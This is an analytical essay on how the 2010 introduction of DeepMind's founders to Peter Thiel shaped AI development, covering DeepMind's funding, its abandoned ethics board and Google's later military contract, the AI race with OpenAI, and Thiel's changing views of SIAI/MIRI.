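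Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument on 3 February 2023. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) took the post as retaliation against Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end. Altman had a rhetorical motive, and nobody places him at the 2010 meeting, so his post is better evidence of what people in the industry believed than of what happened.

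Journalists have since made similar claims. A New York Times profile of Yudkowsky from September 2025, reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, credited him with some of Google's success in AI because he had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Cade Metz, who reported the introduction twice for the same newspaper, has planned a book with a broader thesis. One speaker in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* describes the book as the story of how an obscure internet ideology drove the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The speaker objects that Metz's comparison with religion does not explain how these people think. At DeepMind, the book's thesis fits Legg much better than Hassabis.

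The most valuable testimony comes from Yudkowsky himself. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote that "at a conference we organized" they had introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder. They listed this among the effects of MIRI's work that they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". People seldom invent a story that embarrasses them, so this is good evidence that the introduction took place and that it included Legg. Their account also ties the introduction to the Summit, though the opening reception could count as part of the conference. However, Yudkowsky and Soares admitted only to an introduction and did not write that DeepMind would have failed without it.

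### Other ways to reach Thiel

A sceptic can point out that Hassabis was well prepared. He had a research plan and two co-founders, and he hadn't got the plan or the co-founders through SIAI. Someone that determined might well have found another way to reach an investor, since hearing pitches was part of an investor's job.

But the year of preparation also supports the opposite conclusion. If Hodson is right that Hassabis spent it trying to get an invitation to the Summit, Hassabis must have thought the other routes were worse. An unknown founder from London who wrote to Founders Fund would have been one applicant among many, while a speaker at the Summit had a reason to be in the same room as Thiel.

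Thiel was paying for a third or more of SIAI's budget, so Yudkowsky could probably have introduced Legg and Hassabis to him at any time of year. Cancelling the August Summit might only have delayed the meeting. Without SIAI, they would have had neither the Summit nor Yudkowsky to introduce them.

A short delay would probably have done little harm, because Thiel remained interested in investing further until late 2012. DeepMind could have lost his support if the delay had lasted more than two years, although other investors were becoming interested in AI by then. The Summit organisers' letters about the 2010 programme would help answer the question, especially if they show who proposed Hassabis as a speaker and whether Legg had already asked Yudkowsky for an introduction.

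### The search for other money

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis later recalled. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a blog post by an angel investor, quotes this line and asserts that almost every investor refused. Its reasons are plausible: DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no obvious way to earn any. The investor admits that he would have refused too. But he names none of those who did, and he wrongly says that Hassabis, who had run a games studio for years, had no business experience. Hassabis gave Fortune (2026) a simpler explanation, which was that "nothing was working" in AI in 2010.

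No named investor seems to be on record as having turned DeepMind down or made a rival offer in 2010. The best evidence that other money was available is that about £600,000 of the first round came from investors other than Thiel. That might have paid a handful of researchers for a year or two. But investors in a young company often wait for a well-known firm to commit, and these may have invested only because Founders Fund did.

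The later backers would have been poor substitutes for Thiel. Tallinn did not invest in the first round, and Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both. The *Book Review* on LessWrong cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But both did so years later, when Google had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and investors could see that such a company might be valuable. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a company in London could have done the same in 2010.

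The timing also suggests that Thiel mattered a great deal. If Hassabis is right that Thiel agreed at the first meeting, the founders set up their company knowing that most of its money was probably on the way.

Without Thiel, DeepMind would most likely have started later or smaller. Hassabis had wanted to do this for too long to give up after one refusal, but a smaller company might not have hired the researchers who made DeepMind worth buying. The founders' emails from 2010 and early 2011 could settle much of this if they show whom else they approached and whether the other first-round investors committed before Founders Fund did.

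### Safety terms and what became of them

The case for DeepMind as a gain for safety starts from the assumption that somebody was going to try to build AGI. If so, it was better to fund a company that included Legg, who had warned in 2009 that the technology might arrive before any practical way to make it safe. According to Mallaby, Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", a single group that would reach AGI first, without rivals. He imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. On this view, early funding for DeepMind could have prevented a race by giving one careful team a long lead.

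The founders used their bargaining power when they sold the company in 2014. Google reportedly had to accept an independent ethics board as a condition of the sale, according to a timeline by the researcher Andreas Kirsch in the 2026 blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The post also describes limits on military use as a condition. According to Mallaby, Suleyman pushed hardest for the board.

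Kirsch writes that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and was then "effectively abandoned". This was probably the meeting at SpaceX that Mallaby describes, which Musk attended with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by supporting OpenAI.

The failure exposed a weakness in the plan. A useful overseer had to understand AI and know what DeepMind intended to do, but anyone with that knowledge and money could also start a competitor. With Musk involved, Hassabis lost both the secrecy he needed to keep his lead and the openness he needed for real oversight.

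Google also abandoned its later promises, though it kept them for longer. In 2018 it ruled out AI for weapons and surveillance, and in 2025 it dropped those exclusions in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the contract. He had organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that more than 250 Google employees signed, and had proposed a body to review military uses. When he wrote to Hassabis, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it before Google signed.

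Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. Turner replies that Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind itself pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and that Hassabis cannot reconcile this pledge with removing the ban. Turner's argument is stronger, at least on the written rules. Google may have left Hassabis little choice over the contract, but that would show that the founders had kept little control.

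Kirsch argues that Hassabis had by then stopped trying to negotiate formal controls and put his effort into building trust with Google, on the theory that "Safety isn't about governance structures." Such trust depends on who is in charge, and Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. He still has influence, since his new post covers AGI strategy, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

Hassabis has also used his position to argue for outside controls. In a 2026 essay he proposed an American standards body for the leading AI companies. At first, the companies would voluntarily give it their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Soares welcomed Hassabis's admission that the race was "extremely intense", but complained that he had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. Still, many executives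 would have proposed less, and a fair judgement of DeepMind has to compare Hassabis with whoever would have led Google's AI work in his place, who might never have asked for an ethics board.

Yudkowsky doesn't think such comparisons matter much. In the 2025 profile he called OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, then added, "None of this makes a difference." This follows from his belief that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, however good their intentions. If the technical problem is easier than he thinks, a careful founder could make a large difference, and Thiel's investment in DeepMind looks much better.

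Part of the dispute is factual. The 2014 sale agreement and any minutes of the 2015 meeting could show whether Google broke a binding promise or let a vague one lapse.

### DeepMind and the pace of AI

If other companies would have built the same systems just as fast, the introduction to Thiel did little harm. But Hassabis, in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), called DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, "maybe the start of the modern AI era". He is not a neutral judge, but the match showed a huge audience what neural networks could do.

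Other evidence suggests that the field would have moved quickly anyway. Hinton and his students built their contest-winning 2012 network outside DeepMind. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve with more data and computing power, and it fell behind for a while. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him "This is wartime" a few months later.

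DeepMind may nevertheless have helped to create OpenAI, the rival that overtook it. Musk was bitter that Hassabis had turned down his bid, and called him an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on. A commenter on *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* guessed that Musk expected trouble from AI within five to seven years because he had been talking to Hassabis. If fear and resentment of DeepMind moved Musk to help start OpenAI, DeepMind sped up AI by provoking a competitor as well as through its own research. But Altman called Yudkowsky "critical" to the decision to start OpenAI, so its founders might have gone ahead even without DeepMind.

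Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and argues that in Mallaby's own history, Musk and Altman started it for reasons that had nothing to do with China. He adds that countries have agreed on nuclear treaties despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. If Mallaby is right, removing DeepMind from history would change which companies led more than when they got their results. In the reviewer's account, the race depended on a few people and their quarrels, so a chance meeting in 2010 could have mattered more.

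The introduction most likely sped up work that many people would have tried eventually. Nobody can say with confidence whether it saved months or years. Messages among OpenAI's founders in 2015 would show how much they were reacting to DeepMind, and Google's hiring plans from before January 2014 would show what it intended to build without buying DeepMind.

### What Thiel thought he was funding

Thiel has since described SIAI as a group that wanted to speed up AI. In a January 2023 speech at the Oxford Union, partly transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalled that the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before, and the group had become something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". In his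 account, it had moved from transhumanism, the hope of improving humans through technology, to opposing technology, like the Luddites.

Thiel cited Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" as his final proof. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel had probably made the same complaint two months before Oxford, in a talk called "The End of the Future" that Stanford (2022) scheduled for 4 November.

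MIRI dates the change to about 2022. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that from 2000 until then it mainly did technical research intended to make it possible to build such machines without catastrophe, and only later turned to raising an alarm. Thiel was therefore broadly right that SIAI had wanted somebody to build AGI, but less fair about 2015, when MIRI was still working on how to do it safely. He also left out how cautious the institute had been while he was its main donor. In early 2011 its staff were already withholding research that might help others to build AGI.

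Thiel's donations support his account of his motives. Timelines records his support for MIRI until 2015, the year he says he noticed the change, which is what one would expect from a donor who paid for progress and left when he thought it had stopped. This doesn't prove his account, because he gave it after he had become a public critic of the group and may have made his reasons tidier than they were.

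Thiel did not think the danger was imaginary, either. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* includes a remark, apparently his, that AI is a worry because people have no idea how to make it friendly. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked both the Luddites and the effective altruists, a movement of donors and researchers, many of whom fear AI, but that "they are winning the arguments". He said he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses. According to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he objected mainly to the proposed solution, global control of computing power, which he thought sounded even worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

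So Thiel seems to have paid for safety research at SIAI mostly because he saw it as part of getting to AGI. His investment in DeepMind shows even less sign of a safety motive. In the accounts of the 2010 pitch, he argued about London, and nobody recalls him asking for an ethics board or any limit on what the company could build. Those terms came from the founders three years later. Letters sent with his gifts to SIAI would show how he expected the institute to use the money, and any memo Nosek wrote for Founders Fund would show whether the partners discussed the danger before they invested.
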